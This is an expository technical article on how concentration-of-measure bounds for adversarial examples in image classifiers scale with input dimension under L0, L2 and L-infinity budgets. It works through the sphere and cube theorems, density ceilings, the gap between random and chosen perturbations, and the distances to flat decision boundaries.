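# How concentration-based adversarial bounds scale with input dimension under L0, L2 and L-infinity perturbations

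## Perturbation budgets, norms and the concentration argument

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, a photograph and its altered copy look alike to a person, but the classifier puts them in different classes. Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. demonstrated the effect in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but new attacks soon broke most of the early ones, which led some theorists to ask whether any classifier could do much better.

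Concentration-based bounds rest on a geometric argument. If data are spread widely enough through a space of many dimensions, any region of moderate size lies within a short distance of almost every data point. If that region consists of the points a classifier gets wrong, almost every input has an error close by, whatever the classifier's design. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in 2018 for data on spheres, and other groups soon extended it to other distributions. The strength of the conclusion depends on the number of dimensions, how the data are spread, and what counts as a short distance.

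### Three measures of a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image is thus a point in the cube [0,1]^d. The dimension d is 784 for MNIST (grey 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 150,528 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) at the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

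An attacker might change a grey image of four pixels from x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) to x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5). The change is (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4). Two values changed, so its L0 size is 2. Its L2 size is the Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Its L∞ size is the largest absolute change, 0.4. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) explains that L0 ignores how far each value moved, and L∞ ignores every change except the largest.

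Two points of the cube can differ by at most 1 in L∞, √d in L2 and d in L0. The L2 size of any change is between its L∞ size and √d times its L∞ size. For example, moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74, so a change that is tiny in one norm can be large in another.

### The budgets in use

The budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the adversary may use, measured in a stated norm. Xiong and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a classifier. One fixes ε and counts the inputs that fail, and the other finds the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each input. Benchmarks mostly use the first. Theorems exist for both, but the question of how a bound scales with the input dimension d is usually about the second, for example how large ε must be before half of all inputs fail.

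For L2 and L∞, much current work takes its budgets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, against every listed model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 186 robust models on its four tracks: CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 and at L2 0.5, CIFAR-100 at L∞ 8/255, and ImageNet at L∞ 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also tests ImageNet classifiers at L∞ 4/255. The other two customary budgets, 0.3 in L∞ on MNIST and 3 in L2 on ImageNet, have no RobustBench track and are less established conventions. Some sweeps still include an L2 budget of 3. For example, *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence, reports attacks on a vision transformer at L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3.0.

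L0 budgets need care when compared with the theorems, because most sparse attacks limit the number of changed pixels, while the theorems limit the number of changed values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets the attacker set each chosen pixel to any colour, so a budget of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed values, three per pixel. The choice of count can also affect which attack looks better. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), pixel-wise attacks change fewer pixels, but element-wise attacks change fewer values. Budgets on other small images are similar, with *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) using 10 pixels on CIFAR-100 and 12 on a set of traffic signs.

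| Norm | Dataset | d | Usual budget | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | convention |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 (0.031) | RobustBench, 98 models (Bunzel) |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 (0.016) | RobustBench, 30 models (Bunzel) |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | RobustBench, 20 models (Bunzel) |
| L2 | ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | convention |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5 or 10 pixels on a standard model, 20 on robust ones (at most 15, 30 and 60 values) | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
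| L0 | ImageNet | 150,528 | 20, 50 or 100 pixels (at most 60, 150 and 300 values) | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |

From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d grows 49-fold, so √d grows sevenfold. The L2 budget grows sixfold and stays a little under 1% of the cube's diameter on both datasets. The L∞ budget halves. The pixel budget for robust models falls from 2% of the pixels to between 0.04% and 0.2%. The budgets used in practice therefore follow no single scaling rule, and a theorem about how ε changes with d has to be compared with practice separately for each norm.

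### How a small set comes to be near everything

The ε-expansion of a set A is the set of all points within distance ε of A. Since distance depends on the norm, the same set has different ε-expansions under L0, L2 and L∞.

An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the size of a set's ε-expansion in terms of the size of the set. In the classical version, the sphere has the least area of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume. Surface area determines how fast a set grows as its boundary thickens, so a ball grows more slowly than any other shape of equal volume. These inequalities are useful here because they hold for every shape, and nobody knows the shape of the region where a neural network fails.

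The sphere shows why dimension matters. Take all points at distance 1 from the centre in d dimensions, and let A be the half on which the first coordinate is negative. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so in high dimension a single coordinate is usually very small, and most points in the other half are close to A. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a known bound: the ε-expansion of a half-sphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere, with distance measured along the surface. For ε = 0.1 that is about 62% in 100 dimensions and more than 99.5% in 1,000. By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, the ε-expansion of any other set that fills at least half the sphere is at least as large.

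The concentration function carries this idea over to any probability distribution. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define it, for a distribution μ, a starting probability α and a distance ε, as

h(μ, α, ε) = the smallest value of μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ α,

where A_ε is the ε-expansion of A. The standard textbook version fixes α at 1/2, and some authors record the largest share left outside the expansion instead of the smallest share inside it. A distribution is concentrated if h is close to 1 even for small ε.

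"Concentration" can be misread as meaning that the data crowd into a small region, but such crowding undermines some of the bounds. Earlier work by Pal and colleagues called crowded distributions "concentrated". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) renamed them "localized" because of this clash.

Classifiers usually fail on far less than half of their inputs, so the argument must also work for small sets. Let A be a small set, and suppose its ε-expansion has probability less than one half. The complement B of that expansion then has probability greater than one half, so the ε-expansion of B covers nearly everything. But every point of B is more than ε away from A, so the ε-expansion of B does not intersect A, and A must lie in the small remainder. Any set with probability larger than that remainder therefore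 expands to at least one half within ε and to nearly everything within 2ε. On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the remainder at ε = 0.1 is under 0.5%, so a set with 1% of the points expands to at least half of the sphere at a distance of 0.1 and to more than 99.5% at 0.2.

What remains is to choose the set, and the literature makes two choices.

### Expanding the errors

Let E be the set of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the truth, and let α = μ(E) be the ordinary error rate. An input has an error within distance ε exactly when it lies in E_ε, the ε-expansion of E. The probability of failure under attack is therefore μ(E_ε), which is at least h(μ, α, ε) by the definition of the concentration function.

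The concentration argument requires an error rate above zero, because expanding an empty error set leaves it empty. This condition is easy to meet in practice. In Bunzel's figures, the robust models average 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track and 73.1% on the ImageNet track. The argument also requires the concentration function of the data, for instance of all photographs like those in CIFAR-10, which is harder because no formula for it exists.

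Mahloujifar and colleagues use the same function, h, to define intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier with error rate at least α could reach. If h is 0.3 at some budget, no such classifier can be more than 70% robust at that budget. A low value of h shows that some error set would allow high robustness, but it may not be possible to train a classifier whose errors fall in that set.

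### Expanding everything outside a class

Shafahi and colleagues expand a different set, and their argument also applies to classifiers that make no mistakes. For a class c, let R be the region of the cube that the classifier labels c. If R fills at most half of the cube, its complement fills at least half, so the ε-expansion of the complement covers all of the cube except a small region of volume δ(ε). An input of class c outside that small region is either already misclassified or can be moved out of R by a step of at most ε.

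At this point the argument has a statement about volume and needs one about images. The bridge is the density ceiling U_c, the highest density of class c relative to uniform data. A class can put at most U_c times as much probability into a region as the region has volume, so the safe share of the class is at most U_c·δ(ε), and

share of class c that fails at budget ε ≥ 1 − U_c·δ(ε).

If δ(ε) is one in a million and U_c = 10,000, at least 99% of the class fails. If U_c = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is zero and the bound gives no information. Real image classes have very high values of U_c. The theorems for each norm describe how δ(ε) shrinks.

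The condition on R is mild, since at most one class can fill more than half of the cube. The requirement that the classifier label every point matters more. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier allowed to answer "don't know" could avoid the conclusion by keeping its class regions small, although an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region.

### What counts as an adversarial example

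The two arguments define failure differently. Here f is the classifier, t is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions of failure in the literature by what they compare f(x′) with.

| Definition | x′ counts if | For a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | can exist |
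| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ t(x) | can exist |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ t(x′) | cannot exist |

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the perturbation doesn't change the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Both conditions usually hold for small changes to ordinary photographs. Elsewhere the definitions can give very different results, as Diochnos and colleagues showed for rules on strings of bits that output "yes" only when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 20 bits and the true rule lists 2. An attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's output on a random string, but at most 3 to reach a string on which the two rules disagree. If the learned rule is exactly the true one, the prediction-change definition still gives about 10 flips, while no number of flips is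 enough under the error-region definition.

The error-set argument uses the error-region definition. The class-region argument fits the corrupted-instance definition, since Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the class that x came from. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify it as prediction change, but this makes no difference here because inputs misclassified before any perturbation also count as failures in the theorem.

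Truth proximity also limits the class-region argument. The argument holds for any labelling of the cube, including the true one, in which a person labels every point and uses "none of these" for noise. If no image of class c changes its true label within ε, the true labelling has no failures in that class, so 1 − U_c·δ(ε) is at most zero. Neither U_c nor δ(ε) depends on the classifier, so the bound is then vacuous for every classifier. In the form given above, the bound can never guarantee more failures than there are images whose true label changes within the budget. The error-set argument does not have this limit because it starts from mistakes that the classifier actually makes.

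### When a bound has force

A bound is vacuous at a budget if it forces no failures there, for example when 1 − U_c·δ(ε) ≤ 0. It is binding if it forces failures beyond the classifier's ordinary errors. A bound can be neither. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under L∞ attack in Bunzel's collection correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images, so it already fails on 6.4%. A theorem that guaranteed 5% failures at 8/255 would add nothing for this model, while one that guaranteed 15% would be binding. The error-set bound is never below the ordinary error rate, since a set is part of its own expansion, so its usefulness depends on how far it exceeds that rate.

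AutoAttack reduces the same model's accuracy to 75.28% at 8/255, which proves that this one model fails on at least 24.7% of images. A binding theorem would apply to all models, including those nobody has trained yet. A vacuous theorem is not evidence that a robust classifier exists or that anyone could find one.

Even a binding bound establishes only that a nearby failure exists. Diochnos and colleagues note that all three definitions allow the adversary complete knowledge and unlimited computation. In practice, finding that failure may be hard.

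## L2 bounds and the one-over-root-dimension radius

The class-region argument depends on one geometric quantity, δ(ε), an upper bound on the volume that can lie more than ε away from a set filling half of the space. Shafahi and colleagues derived such a bound for L2 perturbations on the surface of a sphere and inside a cube. The two results agree when the size of a perturbation is measured relative to the size of the image, but they look different in absolute units. On a sphere of radius 1, the distance from the set needed to reach 99% of the points shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while in the cube [0,1]^d a distance of 0.93 is enough for every d.

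### The sphere theorem

As before, A is the half of the unit sphere on which the first coordinate is negative. The theorem depends on how much of the sphere lies more than ε away from A.

The latitude θ of a point is its angle above the edge of A. The points at latitude θ form a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, whose area is proportional to cos(θ)^(d−2). On an ordinary globe, d is 3 and the circles of latitude shrink slowly towards the pole. When d is 3,072, the slice at a latitude of only 3 degrees has 1.5% of the area of the slice at the equator. Almost all of the sphere's area therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole.

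Shafahi and colleagues quote the resulting bound without proof, but a short argument gives it. Let T(ε) be the share of the sphere above latitude ε, and compare it with ½·cos(ε)^(d−1). Both equal ½ at the equator and 0 at the pole. The difference ½·cos(ε)^(d−1) − T(ε) has slope cos(ε)^(d−2)·(k − ½(d−1)·sin ε) for some positive constant k, so it first rises and then falls. Since it starts and ends at zero, it is never negative. The cosine of ε is at most exp(−ε²/2), so

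T(ε) ≤ ½·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).

The published version has √(π/8) ≈ 0.63 in place of ½, which makes it slightly weaker.

This bound supplies δ(ε) for the class-region argument. If a classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere, the safe inputs of class c occupy at most a share 0.63·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2) of it. Multiplying by the density ceiling U_c limits the safe share of the class. Hence

share of class c that fails at ε ≥ 1 − U_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).

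The proof measures distance along the surface of the sphere. The straight line between two points is shorter than the path along the surface, so the same guarantee holds for L2 perturbations.

To reach 99% of uniformly spread points, the exponent (d−1)ε²/2 must equal ln(62.7) ≈ 4.14, so ε = 2.88/√(d−1). At the input dimensions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ε is 0.103, 0.052 and 0.0074. If two classes each fill half of the sphere evenly, U_c is 2 and these values rise slightly, to 0.111, 0.056 and 0.0080.

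Other proofs reach the same rate. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, expanded a classifier's error set on two concentric spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated distribution, with worse constants. Gilmer and colleagues also approximate a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere as normal with variance 1/d. This gives a 99% distance from a half-sphere of 2.33/√d, or 0.083, 0.042 and 0.0060 for the three input sizes. The exponential bound therefore overstates the distance by about a quarter but gets the rate right.

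### From normal data to the cube

The sphere proof does not carry over to images, which lie in a cube. On the sphere, the half-sphere is the slowest-growing set of its size for every ε, but in the cube the slowest-growing shape depends on both volume and ε and has no simple formula. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem with a proof that starts from normally distributed data.

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974, concerns points made of d independent standard normal values. If a set B has probability Φ(a), then

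probability of B_ε ≥ Φ(a + ε).

Half-spaces attain this minimum. For example, the half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most a has probability Φ(a), and the points within ε of it are those whose first coordinate is at most a + ε. The other d − 1 coordinates do not affect either probability, so d does not appear in the bound.

The next step turns normal data into uniform data by applying Φ to each value separately. If z is standard normal, Φ(z) is below any number t between 0 and 1 with probability t, so Φ(z) is uniform. Applying Φ to d independent normal values therefore gives a uniformly random point of the cube. The map also shortens distances, because the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, its value at zero. Two points at L2 distance s are therefore at most s/√(2π) apart after the map.

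Now let A be any set in the cube, and let B be the set of normal points that the map sends into A. B has the same probability as A has volume. Every point within √(2π)·ε of B lands within ε of A. The ε-expansion of A is therefore at least as large as the √(2π)·ε-expansion of B, and the Gaussian inequality gives

volume of A_ε ≥ Φ(α + √(2π)·ε), where Φ(α) is the volume of A.

If A fills half of the cube, α is 0, and its expansion fills at least 89.5% of the cube at ε = 0.5, at least 99% at ε = 0.93 and at least 99.4% at ε = 1. These bounds are the same in 784 dimensions and in 150,528. If A fills only 1% of the cube, α is −2.33, and the bound reaches 50% at ε = 0.93 and 99% at ε = 1.86, twice the radius at which it reaches 99% for a set that fills half of the cube.

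Small class regions are easier to attack because the other classes together fill more than half of the cube. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, at least one class region has a volume of 0.001 or less. At ε = 0.5, at most 0.7% of a region of volume 0.001 is more than ε away from the other classes, compared with up to 21% of a region that fills half of the cube. The distance still does not depend on d.

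A better proof could not replace the constant distance with one that shrinks with d. Cutting the cube in half across its main diagonal gives a set A of points whose values average less than ½. For large d, the signed distance of a random point from the cut is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√12 ≈ 0.29. Expanding A to cover 99% of the cube therefore takes a distance of about 0.67, however large d is. The worst-case distance is thus between 0.67 and 0.93.

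### The corrected exponent

The normal distribution function is awkward to combine with a density ceiling, so Shafahi and colleagues replace it by an exponential. The standard inequality for the normal tail is 1 − Φ(x) < exp(−x²/2)/(√(2π)·x). Putting x = √(2π)·ε gives

share of class c that fails at ε ≥ 1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed on arXiv has exp(−2πε²) instead of exp(−πε²). The error is at the end of the appendix, where the tail inequality lacks the factor ½ in its exponent. The paper uses the correct exponent in its introduction and in a later theorem on whether a class has any vulnerable point. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and state the bound with −πε².

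The diagonal cut confirms that the printed version is false. At ε = 1.5, the expansion of the half-cube leaves out about 10 points in 100 million, but the printed formula allows fewer than 8. The error also matters for a large density ceiling. With U_c = 10^100, the corrected bound guarantees that half of the class fails at ε ≈ 8.5, while the printed one gives 6.0. In general, the printed exponent understates the required perturbation by a factor of about √2.

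### Two units for one distance

Papers often write the rate in the form that suits the sphere. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a paper on why stable classifiers need many parameters, gives a decay on the order of exp(−dε²) for the mass outside an ε-expansion. The cube bound has exp(−πε²), with no d in the exponent.

The sphere has radius 1 in every dimension, but a random point of the cube is about √(d/12) from the centre, which is 8.1 at the dimension of MNIST, 16 at that of CIFAR-10 and 112 at that of ImageNet. The cube's fixed distance of 0.93 is therefore a shrinking fraction of the spread of the data as the dimension grows. If the sphere is enlarged to radius √(d/12), its 99% distance is about 0.83 in every high dimension, close to the cube's 0.93.

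| d | Sphere of radius 1: 99% distance | Cube: 99% distance | Typical distance from the cube's centre | Cube's 99% distance as a share of it | Mean squared change per value | Root mean square change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.103 | 0.93 | 8.1 | 0.115 | 0.0011 | 8.5 |
| 3,072 | 0.052 | 0.93 | 16 | 0.058 | 0.00028 | 4.3 |
| 150,528 | 0.0074 | 0.93 | 112 | 0.0083 | 0.0000057 | 0.6 |

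The last two columns express the same distance as an average change per value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer this unit for images. They set γ = ε²/d, the mean squared error between the original and the altered image, and the bound becomes

share of class c that fails ≥ 1 − U_c·exp(−πdγ)/(2π·√(dγ)).

Here d appears in the exponent again, as it does on the sphere. With γ fixed at 0.0001, a typical value moves by about 2.5 steps out of 255. For uniform data, the expansion of a half-cube then covers at least 76% of the cube at d = 784, 92% at d = 3,072, and all but less than 10^−21 of it at d = 150,528. An image with more values gives the attacker more places to make the same small change, so the L2 size of the total change grows as √d.

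For spread-out data, the radius is constant when measured as a raw L2 length and shrinks as 1/√d when measured relative to the length of the image or as a change per value. A perturbation budget should be compared with the radius in the same units. Shafahi and colleagues call it reasonable to let ε grow as √d, because the diameter of the cube is √d. Under that convention, the exponent grows in proportion to d.

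### Why random noise of the same length rarely works

A perturbation of length 1 can thus move almost any point of the cube across the diagonal cut. If we ignore the walls of the cube, noise of length 1 in a random direction moves only about 2% of points across it at d = 3,072 and 0.3% at d = 150,528.

When the dimension d is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. Only about 1/√d of the length of random noise therefore points towards the boundary, and the rest runs parallel to it. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can point the whole perturbation towards it.

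Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned this into a bound. Let an input lie at distance ε from a flat boundary, and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

½·(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

The proof compares volumes. If the ball has radius r and the shortest successful perturbation has length ε, the part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a half-ball of radius √(r² − ε²). The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so at d = 3,072, noise of length up to 2ε crosses the boundary with probability below 10^−191. For noise of length up to 10ε, the limit is about one in ten million. Noise has a fair chance of crossing only when r is around √d times ε, or about 55ε at this dimension.

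Sutton and colleagues then compared chosen and random perturbations on trained networks. For three datasets of small images, they trained a separate network on each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used the existing networks ResNet50 and VGG19. They searched for a small perturbation that changed each image's label, using a gradient-based attack. For each image where this worked, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the attack's perturbation, and counted the network as fooled if any of them changed the label.

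| Test images | d | Fooled by a chosen perturbation | Of these, fooled by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
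| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

The gap between chosen and random perturbations is large on every dataset, and random noise ten times as long as the chosen perturbation does far less damage on ImageNet than on the small images. The comparison across d is loose, since the ImageNet networks separate 1,000 classes and the others two. The experiment supports the direction of the theorem but not its numbers, because the flat-boundary bound predicts much less damage from noise than was measured. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the length, 2,000 draws should fool at most about 0.02% of the images, but the measured figure was 40.6%. Probably the attack often missed the nearest point on the decision boundary, or the real boundaries curve around the images instead of being flat.

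The result also depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two classes that fill the two halves of a ball and meet at the flat face. The typical distance to the boundary then shrinks with d as fast as the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary, so noise of a fixed length keeps a constant chance of crossing. Uniform data in the cube behave similarly. Noise as long as the typical distance from the centre, √(d/12), moves 25% of the points across the diagonal cut whenever d is large, but noise this long is as large as the differences between images.

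So a classifier can pass a test with random noise and still have a misclassified point close to almost every input. Sutton and colleagues found that training networks on CIFAR-10 with even large random perturbations left them almost as easy to attack and considerably less accurate.

### What the theorem needs from the data

None of the geometry so far involves real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the version of the sphere theorem that expands a classifier's errors as a statement about measure, not about any architecture. Its answer to whether the theorem explains adversarial examples in practice is "likely not by itself". The class-region theorem depends on the data only through the density ceiling U_c, so the strength of its bound depends on how U_c grows with d.

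The theorem still gives a useful bound when the ceiling U_c is large, as long as U_c does not grow exponentially with d. The safe share of a class is at most U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), so the required distance grows only as the square root of the logarithm of U_c. If U_c is a million, half of the class fails by ε ≈ 1.95. Even if U_c grew like a fixed power of d, the required distance would still go to zero relative to the size of the image.

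If U_c grows exponentially with dimension, as exp(a·d) for some rate a > 0, the bound guarantees failures only when πε² is at least about a·d. The required ε then grows as √d, so the relative distance no longer shrinks and the mean squared error stays near a/π however large the image is.

Localized classes produce this kind of growth. If nearly all of a class lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−a·d), its average density there is at least about exp(a·d)/C, and the density ceiling must be at least as high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the bound becomes vacuous for localized classes whenever the allowed mean squared error is small enough compared with a.

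Even very mild localization weakens the guarantee. Suppose that every value of every image lies between 0 and 0.9 and that the images are otherwise spread evenly. A box of side 0.9 has volume 0.9^d, so the rate a is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. The theorem then gives no guarantee for perturbations with mean squared error below about 0.034, a typical change of 47 steps out of 255 per value. At d = 3,072 this is an L2 size of about 10, compared with 0.93 for data that fill the whole cube.

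Guaranteeing even a single vulnerable image in the class has a similar requirement. Shafahi and colleagues prove that one exists at distance ε if the class region fills less than half of the cube and the class itself occupies a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²). At ε = 1 that is 2.2% of the cube, but a class of CIFAR-10-sized images whose pixel values never exceed 0.998 occupies at most 0.2%. The condition is easy to meet at ε = √d, where a class filling a cube of side 0.043 is large enough, but a perturbation of that length can turn any image into any other.

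The theorem may be weaker still for real images, because they may lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube. Such a surface has no volume, so U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface by adding a little uniform noise to every value, then attacking the noisy data. This makes U_c finite, although not necessarily small. With noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, a class whose images nearly coincide has a U_c close to 5^d. The bound then requires a perturbation with a mean squared error of about 0.5, compared with only 0.17 between two unrelated random points of the cube.

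A class with a high density ceiling can still be vulnerable. Suppose two classes each fill half of the box of side 0.9 evenly. Measured against the whole cube, the ceiling U_c is about 2·0.9^(−d), and at d = 3,072 the bound is vacuous for every ε below 10. Stretching the box to the size of the cube lowers the ceiling to 2, and the theorem then shows that, for any classifier, at least 99% of one of the two classes fails at ε = 0.92, in every dimension. The full-cube bound is vacuous because U_c is measured relative to all of pixel space, most of which neither class uses. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note, localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, and the known sufficient condition also requires the classes to be far enough apart.

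## L-infinity bounds and why a larger ball gives no stronger theorem

Most robustness benchmarks use L∞ budgets, so applying the theorem to them requires an L∞ version. This version is no stronger than the L2 one, even though an L∞ budget gives the attacker far more freedom than an L2 budget of the same size. Under L∞, the attacker can change every value of an image by the full budget at once.

On the unit cube, the larger L∞ ball gives no stronger theorem than the L2 ball. Shafahi and colleagues prove the same bound for L2, L∞ and every Lp norm in between: if a set fills half of the cube, its ε-expansion fills at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of it. The L∞ bound follows from the L2 bound because any perturbation of L2 size ε has L∞ size at most ε. In high dimension, the L2 ball makes up only a tiny fraction of the L∞ ball's volume, but the L∞ bound can hardly be improved, because some sets have boundaries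 that are no easier to reach in L∞ than in L2.

### The sizes of the two balls

The L∞ ball of radius ε around an image is a small cube with sides of length 2ε. Its corners, where every value has moved by ε, lie at an L2 distance of ε√d from the image. The volume of the small cube is (2ε)^d, and an L2 ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2)·r^d/Γ(d/2+1), where Γ(d/2+1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even. At equal radius, the ratio of the two volumes is

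(4/π)^(d/2)·Γ(d/2+1).

At d = 3,072, the L∞ ball has about 10^4390 times the volume of an L2 ball of equal radius. Using the CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 multiplies this ratio by (0.0627)^3072, or about 10^−3694. With these budgets, the L∞ ball is still more than 10^696 times as large.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | L2 length of a corner | Typical L2 length of a random point in the L∞ ball | Radius of the L2 ball with the same volume | L2 budget in use |
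|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.51 | 2.95 | 3 |

On ImageNet the comparison of volumes reverses. The corners of the L∞ ball are twice as far from the center as the surface of the L2 ball, but the L2 ball has about 10^1201 times the volume. The L2 ball has radius 3, while an L2 ball with the same volume as the L∞ ball would have radius 2.95, and this small difference is raised to the power 150,528, the input dimension.

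Neither the L2 ball nor the L∞ ball contains the other on either dataset. The L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value from 0.25 to 0.75, while the L∞ budget of 8/255 lets that value rise only to 0.28. The far corners of the L∞ ball help an attacker only if the classifier responds to many values at once.

### Distance to a flat boundary

A half-space is the set of points x on one side of a flat boundary, given by w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a list of d weights. If a point outside it has margin m = w·x + b > 0, an attacker must lower w·x by at least m to move the point into the half-space.

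Under an L∞ limit of ε, each value can move by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the sum by ε·|w_i|. Moving all d values this way lowers the sum by ε·(|w_1| + … + |w_d|), so the L∞ distance is m/(|w_1| + … + |w_d|). Under L2, the best move is directly opposite to w, and the distance is m/√(w_1² + … + w_d²). Under L1, which adds up the absolute changes, the best move changes only the value with the largest absolute weight, and the distance is m/max|w_i|.

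Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove the general rule for every p ≥ 1:

Lp distance to the half-space = m/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Mathematicians call the norm with index q the dual of the norm with index p. The rule does not cover L0.

The ratio of the L2 distance to the L∞ distance is therefore ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2. It equals 1 if only one weight is non-zero, and √d if all weights have the same size. At d = 3,072, moving from L2 to L∞ can shorten the distance to a boundary 55-fold or leave it unchanged.

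For uniformly random points of the cube, the two extreme boundaries are the cut at x_1 = ½, which depends on only one coordinate, and the diagonal cut, where the coordinates average ½.

| Boundary, d = 3,072 | Typical L1 distance | Typical L2 distance | Typical L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Average of all values | 16 | 0.29 | 0.0052 |

A theorem about every classifier has to cover both the boundary on one value and the boundary on the average of all values, so its guarantee is limited by whichever is harder to reach. In L1 that is the boundary on the average, whose distance grows as √d, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues weakens to Φ(√(2π)·ε/√d). In L2 the two are equally hard to reach. In L∞ the boundary on the average is 55 times closer than in L2, but the boundary on one value is still 0.29 away, so the larger ball gives no stronger theorem.

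### Both boundaries at 8/255

With the boundary on one value, the half of the cube where x_1 ≤ 0.5 expands to x_1 ≤ 0.5314, so the share within reach rises from 50% to 53.1%. The general bound, Φ(√(2π)·8/255), is also 53.1% and differs only in the third decimal of the percentage. A better proof therefore could not noticeably raise the L∞ guarantee for uniform data at this budget. Shafahi and colleagues note that such sets exist and conclude that their L∞ theorem is nearly tight.

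For the second boundary, the sum of 3,072 independent uniform values has a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16. Moving every value down by 8/255 lowers the sum by 96.4, about six standard deviations, so the expansion covers all but roughly one point in a billion.

Boundaries between these extremes depend on the average of k values, and the same budget moves that average by √(12k)·ε standard deviations.

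| Values that the boundary uses | Shift at 8/255, in standard deviations | Share of the cube within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 53.1% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | more than 99.9% |
| 3,072 | 6.0 | all but about one in a billion |

If a classifier spreads its weight over about 15% of the values, an allowed perturbation can already reach its decision boundary from 99% of the cube. The theorem's guarantee is weak because it also covers boundaries that depend on only about ten values. Almost any image classifier uses far more, and nobody would choose such boundaries for photographs.

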